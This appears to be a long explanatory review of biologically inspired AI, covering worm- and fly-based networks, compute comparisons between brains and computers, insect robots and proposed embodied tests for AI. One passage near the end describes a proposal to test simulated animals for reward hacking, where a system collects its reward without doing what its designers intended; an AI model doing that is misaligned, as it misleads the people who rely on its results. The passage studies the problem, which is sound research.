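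Silencing DNa01 and DNa02 would stop Eon's fly from steering, but that result would be uninformative because Eon connected those neurons to the steering. A better target would be aBN1, which lies between the antennae and aDN1. Eon didn't connect aBN1 to the body, so its effect on grooming would have to come from the wiring. Real flies need aBN1 for at least some of their antennal grooming, and researchers could measure whether silencing it shortens grooming by a similar amount in Eon's fly and in real flies.

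Eon could also test how the simulated fly chooses between behaviours, for example by covering its antennae in dust while it eats and recording whether it stops to groom. If Eon published its prediction before testing living flies with different amounts of dust and sugar, a good match couldn't be due to the controller, which only carries out the behaviour that the brain model selects. Hand-chosen settings could still explain the match, so Eon would need to finalize them before the test. Skuhersky's standard for a good simulation requires this kind of prediction for many more disturbances.

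Behavioural tests might still miss errors inside the brain, so the Carboncopies Foundation also wants researchers to compare internal activity, for example by checking whether the virtual fly has the same internal compass as a real one. It would be hard for a trained controller to help the virtual fly pass this test, because the compass is a pattern of brain activity that the controller does not affect.

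The foundation also asks whether an upload carries the memories of the individual fly. To find out, researchers would have to teach a living fly something before preserving and mapping its brain, then test the simulation for that memory. They can't do this with the map that Eon used, because that fly's brain has already been mapped.

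## Artificial networks designed after worm circuits

Brunton and her colleagues gave a fly's body a worm's wiring to show how little the wiring might matter. Other researchers borrow from the worm because they expect its circuits to make artificial networks smaller, quicker to train or easier to understand. Their designs should be judged by whether the borrowed parts do anything that an ordinary network of the same size wouldn't, rather than by whether the networks behave like a worm.

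### Neurons that change speed

The best-known attempt started with the worm's neurons, not its wiring. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, built recurrent networks in which every neuron follows this equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the neuron's state, analogous to its voltage. τ is its time constant, which sets how slowly the state fades when there is no input. f is the strength of the incoming signal, which depends on the input and the state of the other neurons, so it changes from moment to moment. A is the level the signal pushes the neuron toward.

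The equation can be rearranged as −x/τ + f(A − x). The first term is a leak that pulls the state back to zero. The second pulls it toward A and weakens as the state approaches A, so even a very large input can't push the neuron past that level.

Because f multiplies x, it also changes how fast the neuron responds. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). If τ is 10 seconds, the effective time constant is 5 seconds when f is 0.1 per second and 1 second when f is 0.9 per second. After one second of steady input, the neuron has covered 18% of the distance to its final level with the lower f and 63% with the higher one. In an older type of continuous-time network, where the time constant would stay fixed at 10 seconds, it would have covered about 10% in both cases.

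This behaviour comes from models of real neurons with graded signals, some of them from animals other than *C. elegans*. An earlier paper, *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018), took its synapses from models of *Ascaris*, the leech and *C. elegans*. Hasani and his co-authors describe the networks as only "loosely inspired by biology".

The learning method comes from ordinary machine learning. An algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backward through earlier time steps to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce it (gradient descent). Worms learn too, but Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 review of worm-inspired AI that this procedure has no known biological counterpart.

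Hasani and colleagues compared the liquid network with four other recurrent designs on seven tasks involving data that change over time, and it did best on four of the tasks. On traffic prediction its squared error was 0.099, against 0.169 for the runner-up. But it led by only 94.63% to 94.54% at detecting whether a room was occupied, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. It came last, narrowly, at recognising human activities.

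The researchers also acknowledge that vanishing gradients make it hard for their networks to learn from events far in the past. If each step back in time preserves 90% of the training signal, for example, only about 0.003% is left after 100 steps.

### Steering a car with 19 neurons

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, used liquid neurons to keep a car in its lane. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, reduce each camera picture to 32 numbers. A network of 19 control neurons and 253 connections turns these numbers into a steering command.

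The arrangement roughly follows the worm's. Signals pass from sensory neurons to interneurons, then to command neurons (which in the worm help control crawling) and finally to a motor neuron, with some connections feeding back. Liu and colleagues write that the 19 neurons accurately replicate ten sensory neurons, five interneurons, three command neurons and one motor neuron of the worm. This breakdown is doubtful because they also treat the 32 image features as the sensory input, and the original paper counts those separately from the 19. The worm also has far more than one motor neuron, so the network can't be a replica of its circuit.

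Even the sparse wiring only loosely resembles the worm's. Each of the 19 neurons could receive signals from 51 sources (32 inputs and 19 neurons), which makes 969 possible connections. The network uses 26% of them, whereas the worm's connectome, by one count, has 3.2% of its possible connections. But a network this small could hardly be as sparse as the worm's, since 3.2% of 969 is about 31 connections, fewer than one for each of the 32 inputs.

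| Part of the steering system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Graded neurons with variable response speed | Models of neurons in worms and leeches |
| Order of the layers, feedback and sparse wiring | The worm's nervous system, in outline |
| Image processing | Convolutional networks |
| Strength of each connection | Gradient descent |

The system's steering errors were comparable to those of a purely convolutional network and two other recurrent networks, according to Synced (2020). The whole system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and its control network was 970 times sparser than that of an LSTM, a widely used recurrent design. Lechner and colleagues also report that the system was more robust and generalised better than much larger ones. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, 2018) had earlier claimed that its networks matched deep networks while keeping each cell's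 activity interpretable.

In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that the network focuses on the kerb and the horizon, and that researchers can identify what every cell does in any driving decision. This would help an engineer check the system for faults. But the activity of 19 neurons is easy to plot whether or not a worm inspired the design, so the network may be easy to interpret mainly because it is small. The comparisons with the larger networks can't settle this, because those networks differ in size, wiring and type of neuron all at once. A better comparison would keep the 19 liquid neurons and 253 connections and change only which neurons are connected.

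### What Liquid AI kept

Hasani and Lechner later co-founded Liquid AI, which makes language models small enough to run on phones and laptops. Several steps separate these models from the worm, and each step removed some of the biology.

Liquid neurons are slow to run because a computer has to solve their equations in many small steps. Hasani and others later designed CfC, which replaces these steps with a formula that approximates the solution. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) reports that CfC is as accurate as the original and needs much less computation. The same overview describes Liquid AI's LFM2 models, which have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, as "liquid-inspired".

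Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company chose the design of its LFM2 models. An automated search assembled candidate models from many kinds of building block, including CfC and another liquid design. The company ran the candidates on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip, rejected those that were too slow or used too much memory, and compared the rest on speed, memory use and more than 50 quality tests.

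The search repeatedly selected a simple combination of layers with no liquid neurons. Most layers are short convolutions, and the rest use attention, the standard mechanism by which a language model relates distant parts of a text. The 1.2-billion-parameter model, for example, has ten convolution layers and six attention layers. Each convolution layer combines information from three neighbouring positions in the text. It also multiplies the signal by values calculated from the text, using one set before this step and another after it.

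These multipliers, or gates, are the part of LFM2 most similar to the liquid neuron, because the input controls how signals pass through. But gates are common in machine learning, and LSTMs had them long before liquid networks existed. LFM2 otherwise keeps very little from the worm. It has no differential equation, leak or time constant, and its layers aren't modeled on the worm's.

This is fairly strong evidence against liquid neurons for language models on small devices, since the company had every reason to choose them if they worked best. It is weaker evidence against other uses. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) notes that continuous-time networks naturally handle measurements taken at irregular intervals, a problem that doesn't arise with text.

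### Borrowing the circuit for crawling

Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022) borrowed more of the worm's wiring. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, they used the worm's circuit for forward crawling to control Swimmer, a standard test body in AI research. Swimmer is a simulated chain of six rigid links that swims by bending its five joints.

Each joint has its own small copy of the circuit. When the joint in front bends left, a neuron on the left excites the left muscle and inhibits the right one, so the next joint bends left too. An artificial oscillator swings the first joint from side to side, and the bend travels down the body. The simulated worm described earlier moves in much the same way, with each segment copying the one in front.

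The controller has four adjustable parameters because every joint uses the same connection strengths. It swam well before any training. After training, it did about as well as a fully connected network with 73,226 parameters, and it learned from much less experience. Fully connected networks with as few as 74 parameters did worse, so having few parameters isn't an advantage in itself. The controller also worked on bodies with a different number of joints, without retraining.

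The researchers then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. When they set each connection's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) at random and let it change during training, the controller failed to learn in the time allowed. But when they also added all the missing connections, the network learned to swim about as well as the original. The right signs seem to be needed from the start only when the circuit is sparse.

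Bhattasali and colleagues report no comparison with a random circuit of the same size in their main experiments. It is also unclear how much the connectome contributed, because they simplified the circuit using what biologists already knew about crawling and gave every connection the right sign and a sensible strength. The early success therefore depended on knowing how the circuit works as well as how it is connected. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) extends the approach to rats, as its title indicates.

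### Testing against random wiring

In *Biological Connectomes as a Representation for the Architecture of Artificial Neural Networks*, Schmidgall, Schuman and Parsa (2022) tested the worm's motor circuit against a scrambled version. They converted the motor circuit into an artificial network and trained it on Swimmer with a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm. The scrambled network had the same number of neurons and synapses and the same balance of excitation and inhibition, but not the worm's specific connections.

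| Network | Score at the start | Final score on Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Worm's numbers, scrambled connections | about 22 | 146.4 |
| Fully connected | about 0 | 96.2 |
| Sparse, with randomly chosen density and signs | about 0 | 63.7 |

The scrambled network easily beat the fully connected one, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the worm's precise wiring. Schmidgall and colleagues report that the exact circuit did even better but don't say by how much. With the simplest type of neuron, it started with a score of around 50. These starting scores don't show what the wiring can do without learning, because the researchers had already tuned the initial values for 1,000 rounds.

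The advantage disappeared on other tasks. When the researchers used the worm's circuit to control a running, two-legged robot or to recognise handwritten digits, it stopped improving early and did much worse than a fully connected network. They suggest that the circuit restricts a network to the kind of behaviour the circuit evolved to produce, such as the rhythmic bending that helps a worm-shaped body swim.

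The way researchers scramble a network affects what a comparison with it can show. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes two methods for the fly's visual system. One places the same number of connections at random. The other swaps the ends of existing connections, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B, and every neuron keeps its original number of inputs and outputs. The second is a stricter test because a brain's wiring might help only by giving a few neurons many connections, and swapping preserves that feature. Schmidgall's scrambled network matched the worm's totals but apparently not each neuron's number of connections, so the exact circuit could have done better only because a few of its neurons have many connections.

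Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, compared the worm's wiring with many altered versions. They used the wiring of 297 worm neurons for reservoir computing, so they trained only the decoder. They measured properties such as how well the network's activity preserved earlier inputs, under 96 combinations of settings.

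The worm's wiring gave relatively steady results across the settings, so it might save an engineer some tuning. Some altered versions performed better on average, but they also tended to be more sensitive to the settings.

Two features of the method make even this result uncertain. The researchers rescaled every network so that activity fed back on itself with the same overall strength. If the target is 0.95, rescaling cuts the connections of a network that starts at 2 to less than half their strength and almost doubles those of a network that starts at 0.5. Differences between networks could therefore come from the rescaling as well as from the wiring. Also, 1,864 of the 3,604 connections had no clear predicted sign, so Churchland and colleagues assigned their signs at random, in the same proportions as in the remaining connections.

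### Does the worm help AI in general?

Liu and colleagues are much more optimistic. They argue that evolution has made the worm's circuits simple and efficient, and that networks based on them perform significantly better than traditional ones. Besides the steering network, they rely mainly on two lines of image-recognition research.

The first comes from a team led by Xuebin Wang, who also co-wrote the review. The team looked for the circuit that worms use when learning to avoid the smell of a harmful bacterium. They found 338 genes whose activity changed after learning, identified 11 neurons in which these genes are normally most active, and added strongly connected partners to get a circuit of 22 neurons and 21 connections. They then arranged standard image-processing modules in a similar pattern. The resulting network reportedly did better than traditional models on four image datasets.

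It isn't clear why a circuit for avoiding smells should help to classify pictures. The network replaces the circuit's neurons with ordinary modules and keeps only the pattern of connections. The review mentions no comparison with the same modules connected in a different pattern, so the improvement could come from the modules or from how the team trained them.

The other line of work, Elegans-AI, builds the worm's connectome into larger networks. It used randomly rewired connectomes as a control, which is the right kind, and the real connectome reportedly outperformed them. An earlier project, *ElegansNet* (2023), also argued that the connectome's structure is useful for deep learning, partly because slight rewiring disrupts a pattern in how its neurons are linked. But that disruption doesn't necessarily make a network worse at a task.

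The reported accuracy of Elegans-AI is hard to believe. According to the review, it correctly classified 99.99% of images in CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 categories. The test set has 10,000 images, so this would mean a single mistake, and a set that large almost certainly contains more than one mislabelled or ambiguous picture. An error in the evaluation, such as test images ending up in the training data, seems more likely than a nearly perfect classifier. The review repeats the figure without comment. One of its three referees was Francesco Bardozzo, the first author of the Elegans-AI paper.

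The review also claims that liquid neurons fundamentally solve the vanishing-gradient problem, but Hasani and his co-authors list that problem as a limitation of their networks. The review doesn't cite Schmidgall's study, whose results on running and digit recognition are the clearest evidence against a general benefit.

The evidence supports the narrower claims that the worm's crawling circuit is a good starting point for controlling a body that moves like a worm, and that small, sparse networks can match much larger ones on some control tasks. Schmidgall's scrambled network suggests that engineers could get much of this benefit without copying the worm's wiring, by choosing the right number and balance of positive and negative connections.

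## Insect-level AI as a claim about computing power and robots

An older use of "insect-level" in AI compared the computing power of nervous systems and machines, regardless of how the neurons were connected. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec ranked animals and computers on one scale of computing power. He judged that laboratory computers roughly matched the nervous systems of insects, and that the best machines of the time also behaved more like insects than like people. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

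### Moravec's scale

Moravec based his scale on the retina, one of the best understood circuits in the human nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that a computer would need to run at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which is ten times the figure in *Mind Children*.

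Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second works out to 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he assumed an efficient program that imitates what about a thousand neurons do together. This assumption is harder to justify for insects, because he also thought each of their neurons had its own fixed function.

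His insect figures are also inconsistent. He gave insects 100,000 neurons, which at 1,000 instructions per second each would need 100 MIPS, but the same chapter equates "insect brainpower" with 1 MIPS. An earlier essay, *Robots That Rove*, gives the smartest insects a million brain cells, which would require 1,000 MIPS. At one doubling every 18 months, computers take about ten years to improve a hundredfold, so the choice of figure could easily move the date when they reached "insect level" by a decade or two.

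### A measurement or a figure of speech

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the same comparison to argue that AI had progressed slowly because its early hardware was too weak. He wrote that the computers of the 1970s had about as much computing power as insects and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". He quoted Moravec's explanation that the hardware then stayed weak for decades because researchers bought cheaper machines as their funding fell, which cancelled out the improvement in computers.

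Readers have disagreed about how literally to take Bostrom's remark. He gave no examples of an insect-like system and moved on to another point, so he may have meant little more than "not very clever". His argument about hardware also doesn't need a precise comparison with insects, and later progress has supported it, since neural networks improved greatly once researchers had more computing power.

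Some people have used comparisons between AI and insects as evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. They reason that if insect-level ability appeared at the same time as insect-level computing power, human-level ability may appear with human-level computing power. This argument requires measuring what the machines could do, but people only had the impression that AI had reached insect level. They had it in the 1970s, the 1980s and the late 2010s, although computers were vastly more powerful by the last of these periods. If ability closely follows computing power, at most one of these dates can be right.

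In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates and expected that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade would make reptile-like senses and movement possible. Computers became hundreds of times faster in that decade, but no robot of 2001 could run, hunt and look after itself like a lizard. This doesn't refute Moravec, who said only that the hardware would make such abilities possible, but it shows how far behaviour can lag behind computing power.

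### Counting operations in a worm and a fly

A more direct method is to count the signals in a nervous system:

operations per second = (synapses × signals per second × operations per signal) + (neurons × operations per neuron per second)

Bostrom left out the second term, which covers the computation that determines when each neuron fires. He assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, which he treated as 5 operations. This gave about 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He considered this figure close to an upper limit because many neurons seem to do the same work.

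In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), Eleni Shor used both terms in an estimate for the honeybee. The values came from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the human brain: 0.1 to 1 signal a second at each synapse, 1 to 100 operations per signal, and 100 to 1 million operations a second for each neuron. Shor assumed that these values also hold for bees, but was very unsure of this.

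The table applies both sets of values to the neuron and synapse counts given earlier for the worm and the adult fly's brain.

| Values used | Worm, operations per second | Fly brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's lowest | 30,000 | 19 million |
| Shor's central (0.3 signals, 10 operations per signal, 10,000 per neuron) | 3 million | 1.6 billion |
| Bostrom's | 2.5 to 10 million | 27 billion |
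| Shor's highest | 300 million | 145 billion |

An instruction isn't exactly the same as an operation, but a machine running at Moravec's 1 MIPS falls well short of the fly in every row of the table. With the central values, it falls short of even the worm. So if the computers of the 1970s matched any animal in the table, it was probably the nematode.

Nvidia's B200, a processor for AI data centres, exceeds all of these figures. It can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which would be enough for about 14,000 fly brains using the highest values and over a million using the central ones. This is a peak speed, and a chip designed for dense blocks of arithmetic would waste much of its capacity on a brain's sparse connections. But even at 1% efficiency, it could run about 140 fly brains using the highest values.

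The estimate for the worm is less certain than the animal's small size might suggest. With Shor's central values, about 98% or more of the operations come from the second term, so the result depends almost entirely on a figure for human neurons. "Signals per second" also means little for worm neurons that use graded voltages. A simulation would have to update those voltages many times a second, and updating every synapse 100 times a second with 5 operations per update would give the same result as Bostrom's values. None of the rows includes neuropeptides. The short-range peptide network would add about 31,000 links, more than the number of synapses, though most could probably be updated less often.

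### Does equal computing power bring equal ability?

Shor wanted to know whether a machine and a bee with similar computing power would perform similarly on the same task. For the bees, Shor used a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The researchers trained the bees to choose the picture identical to the sample, then tested them with new pictures, where the right choice matched the sample only in category, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

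Shor compared the bees with an image classifier that scored 72.8% when choosing between five categories, and estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% on a test with five options. The classifier needed about 20 million operations per picture. For the bees, Shor counted a third of the brain's estimated computing power for five seconds, or about 20 billion operations. The classifier therefore seemed to do slightly better with about a thousandth of the computation.

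This comparison is unfair to the bees. The classifier could only sort pictures, while the bees were also flying through a maze and had never been trained to sort pictures by category. The images probably looked very small and blurred to them. The five seconds was also a guess, and using half a second instead would reduce the gap to a factor of 100. Shor pointed out most of these problems but still took the result as modest support for using brains to estimate how much computing AI needs, because a thousandfold gap is comparable to the uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

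This is a weak test because Shor's ranges allow anything from about 200 million to 1.1 trillion operations a second for a bee's brain, so very different results would have counted as rough agreement. The test also covers only one visual task.

### A nematode in a forecast of advanced AI

Shor was testing part of a forecast that Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation this would take.

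The most demanding was the evolution anchor. It assumes that training might take as much computation as evolution used to get from the first animals with neurons to humans. Most animals over that time were small, so Cotra assumed that the average one did about as much computing as a nematode, or 10⁴ operations a second. She multiplied this by the number of animals alive at once and by roughly a billion years, rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds:

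10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

The total depends heavily on the nematode figure, which is roughly one operation a second for each of the worm's synapses and is below the lowest estimate in the table above. Using 3 million operations a second instead would raise the total 300-fold, and using 300 million would raise it 30,000-fold. If the price of computation halved every two years, the training would first become affordable about 16 years later with the 3 million figure and about 30 years later with the 300 million figure.

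The calculation has bigger problems than the nematode figure, though. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which would raise the total. But evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, so engineers who aim for it might need much less computation. Cotra treated the anchor as close to an upper limit and gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast, so even a large error in the nematode figure would have moved her median date of about 2050 very little.

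Reviewers of the forecast have mostly criticised other parts of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that such comparisons are almost useless for predicting dates. Shor accepted the general method and entered a brain-to-machine ratio based on the bees into Cotra's model. This brought the median forward to about 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to 2045 because the evidence was uncertain.

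Later reviewers found that Cotra's most consequential error was in the assumed speed of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, when there was very little research on the question. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that it had halved about every eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every three years reduces the requirement about 10-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, mostly after further thought and discussion.

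### Brooks builds an insect

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the insect comparison more literally. Most AI researchers in the 1980s tried to imitate human reasoning on powerful computers. Brooks instead started from the observation that insects manage very well with very little brain, according to a column about his "Insect Lab" in Science Musings (1990). He wanted to build complete creatures that could survive in ordinary surroundings, then add more abilities.

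His best-known insect was Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it forward and backward and another to raise and lower it. Genghis had 57 small programs that ran at the same time and exchanged simple messages, instead of one central program with a map and a plan.

Brooks added these programs in layers and tested the robot after each one. The first layer made it stand. The second made it walk, mainly through three rules:

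1. One program tells the legs when to lift, in a fixed order.
2. Any leg that is in the air swings forward.
3. Another program adds up the forward and backward positions of all six legs. If the total isn't zero, it moves the legs on the ground to correct it.

Suppose a raised leg swings forward by 20 degrees. The total is then 20, so the other five legs each push back by 4 degrees, and the body moves forward. Changing the order in which the legs lift changes the gait, while the other two rules stay the same.

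Later layers helped Genghis cope with rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and use its whiskers. The last layers made the robot wait until its infrared sensors detected a warm body, then follow it. A higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower layer kept running, so the robot could still walk if the program for following people failed. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

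Brooks expected the same approach to eventually lead to human-like intelligence, partly because of how long the stages of evolution took. In his account, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, and humans only in the last few million years. Most of that time therefore went into evolving creatures that could move and sense their surroundings. He concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once those abilities exist.

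The evidence for this is weak. Insects may have taken a long time to appear because cells, muscles and senses had to evolve first, whereas engineers can buy motors and cameras. The last step may also have been quick only because it started from the large brains of apes, which no insect robot has. The philosopher David Kirsh raised a different objection in his 1991 reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, arguing that many human activities require concepts and reasoning about things that aren't present, so adding more layers that react to sensors wouldn't be enough for them.

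Later events mostly support Kirsh. In 1993, Brooks skipped robots modeled on intermediate animals and began building Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso. Cog learned to coordinate its eyes and arms, but it had nothing close to a child's abilities when the project ended about a decade later. Brooks's methods were much more successful in practical robots. He co-founded iRobot in 1990, and the company's Roomba vacuum cleaner, released in 2002, cleaned floors without a map by combining simple responses to walls, drops and dirt. Language models learned to reason and hold conversations by training on text, without first learning to control a body.

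### Robots that borrow from insects now

More recent insect-inspired robots usually copy one ability. AntBot, a six-legged robot that Dupeyroux, Serres and Viollet presented in 2019, finds its way home as desert ants do. A desert ant may wander for a long time in search of food, but it can return in an almost straight line because it keeps a running total of its movements. If it travels distance dᵢ in direction θᵢ on each leg of its journey, its position relative to home is

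x = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ and y = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ

An ant that has gone 3 metres east and 4 metres north, for example, is 5 metres from home. AntBot finds its direction from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which ants also use, and estimates distance from its steps and from how the ground moves past its sensors. On outdoor trips of up to about 14 metres, it returned home with an average error of 0.67% of the distance travelled, or less than 10 centimetres, which is excellent for a robot without GPS. On longer trips, though, small errors would accumulate, and ants can correct them by recognising landmarks.

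A 56-gram drone from Delft University of Technology, described in *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024), combines both methods. On the way out, it stores heavily compressed panoramic images at widely spaced points. On the way back, it travels between these points by tracking its own movement and uses the image stored at each one to correct its position. It followed routes of up to 100 metres while storing less than 20 bytes per metre, or less than 2 kilobytes in total. The drone only retraces routes it has already flown, without searching for anything or deciding where to go.

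Other robots imitate how insect neurons signal. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2024), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues used a network of 28,800 spiking neurons to fly a drone. The drone's camera records only changes in brightness, which the network uses to estimate how the drone is moving. The drone could hover, land and fly sideways. The network ran 200 times a second on Intel's Loihi chip and added only 7 to 12 milliwatts to the chip's idle power of 0.94 watts. A flying honeybee uses roughly 0.05 watts for its entire body, about a twentieth of the chip's idle power.

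The drone's neuron count doesn't make it insect-like either. Its network has nearly ten times as many neurons as a fly larva's brain but only measures motion and controls flight, while the larva's brain lets it find food, avoid danger and learn from smells.

Engineers have also built flying robots close to the size of real insects. Kim, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Acrobatics at the insect scale*, reported that their 750-milligram robot hovered for about 1,000 seconds, far longer than earlier robots of its kind. But unlike a honeybee, which carries its own eyes, brain and fuel, the robot gets its power through a wire, and outside cameras and computers track and control it.

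Biologists are still finding abilities for engineers to copy. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a computer model of how bees recognise complicated patterns with very few neurons. In the model, the bee's flight movements shape what it sees and make the patterns easier to learn. The same method might let a small robot recognise objects without a large network, although the researchers tested it in a simulated bee brain, not a robot.

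A honeybee also does many things that none of these robots are designed to do. It finds flowers it has never visited, learns which ones are worth returning to, and gathers its own food. It defends its nest, and it keeps working when the wind changes or its wings become worn. When it finds good food, it can dance to tell its nestmates how far away the food is and in which direction (Giurfa, 2025, *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*). A brain of less than a million neurons controls all of these behaviours and has to select between them as the bee's needs change. AntBot and the Delft drones don't have to do this, because their designers chose their tasks in advance.

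## Proposals to test AI against simple animals

The engineers who built AntBot and the Delft drones each reproduced one insect ability in a robot. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "embodied Turing test", which would instead check whether a machine can do what a whole animal does.

In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge converses with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. An artificial animal, whether a robot or a simulation, would pass the embodied version if its behaviour were indistinguishable from the real animal's. Each species would have its own test, which might require an artificial beaver to build a dam or an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Passing would make a machine "animal-level" only in its behaviour, because the test sets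 no conditions on how the machine works inside.

The 27 researchers behind the proposal suggest working through the tests roughly in evolutionary order, from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates. Nearly all animals move toward food and away from danger. More complex animals build on this by combining sight with smell, returning to useful places, and weighing food against risk. Even worms do most of these things to some extent, so the later tests would mostly require better versions of the same abilities.

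Zador and his co-authors also think that once a system faithfully reproduces one species, adapting it to others, even humans, may be straightforward. They cite how quickly animals evolve the physical skills that new surroundings demand. But even quick evolution can take thousands of generations, and it starts with an already functioning animal.

In 2022, they judged that no AI system was close to passing. They called for standard tests, competitions and a shared computing facility, because training one network to control a body could take days on specialised hardware.

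### The argument from innate ability

Zador (2019) makes part of the case for starting with animals in *A critique of pure learning*. He points out that young animals are competent too early to have learned everything they can do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. By contrast, engineers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one network to answer questions about images. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect that many.

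Some of his best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from their foster mothers.

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, and that animals learn quickly because they start with useful wiring. That wiring has to come from the genome, which in most animals is too small to list every connection. For N neurons, a full list needs log₂ N bits per synapse to identify the target neuron, and each nucleotide can hold two bits.

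| Nervous system | Bits per synapse | Bits for the whole list | Bits the genome can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (302 neurons, 7,000 synapses) | 8.2 | 58,000 | about 200 million |
| Adult fruit fly's brain (139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses) | 17 | 930 million | about 300 million |
| Human brain (10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁴ synapses) | 37 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 6 billion |

The human genome is too small by a factor of about 600,000 to specify every connection in the brain. Zador therefore argues that it must contain rules for wiring a brain, and he calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. The fly's genome comes closer to having enough room, and a shorter list might fit because many of the fly's synapses join the same pairs of neurons. The worm's genome has plenty of room to specify every connection, but it evidently doesn't fix them all, since genetically identical worms differ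 in some of their connections.

Zador thinks the bottleneck may be useful as well as unavoidable. A genome that can't store every detail has to keep general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He suggests that AI researchers look for similar rules instead of copying all of a trained network's connections into the next one.

A colt needs little practice partly because natural selection has already acted on countless earlier animals. Zador writes that one could fairly rename the training of artificial networks "supervised evolution", since it has to do the work of both evolution and learning. If so, a network's long training doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks some mechanism that animals have. Engineers may be able to supply the equivalent of innate knowledge by other means.

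Like Brooks, Zador reasons from the timing of evolution. He suggests that human intelligence may be only a small step beyond a mouse's because modern humans appeared so recently. This argument has the same weakness as Brooks's, because modern humans evolved from apes.

### Simulated organisms and borrowed tasks

The embodied Turing test uses animals as a standard for AI to match. Sarma and colleagues had earlier proposed that AI researchers experiment on simulated animals. The researchers would start with simulations of the worm, the fruit fly and the zebrafish, then change the circuits freely, dropping biological realism wherever it got in the way. They might learn, for example, whether having a body helps a system form concepts from few examples.

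Sarma and his co-authors also wanted to run AI safety tests on these virtual organisms. One test would check for reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended. They compare this to addiction in animals, and suggest testing whether adding a module to a simulated brain would make reward hacking less likely. The plan needs working simulations, but BAAIWorm can't learn, so it couldn't develop anything like an addiction. The embodied Turing test avoids this problem because an entrant can use any kind of controller.

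The Animal-AI Testbed uses experiments from animal psychology but does not model a particular species. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the software behind it as a virtual laboratory. A simple round agent moves around a walled arena 40 times as wide as itself. It gains reward by touching green and yellow balls, which represent food, and loses reward in red zones, which represent something like an electric shock. Researchers add ramps, tunnels, blocks and transparent walls to recreate experiments on animals.

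The testbed has 300 tasks with three variants each, arranged in ten levels. The first level only requires the agent to fetch food in an open arena. In a later level, food rolls behind a wall, and the agent has to remember that it still exists. The last level includes a version of a string-pulling experiment, in which the agent must use a U-shaped block to drag food out of a red zone. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) explain in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that the testbed, unlike tests built around a single task such as chess, is meant to test whether a system can solve certain kinds of new problem.

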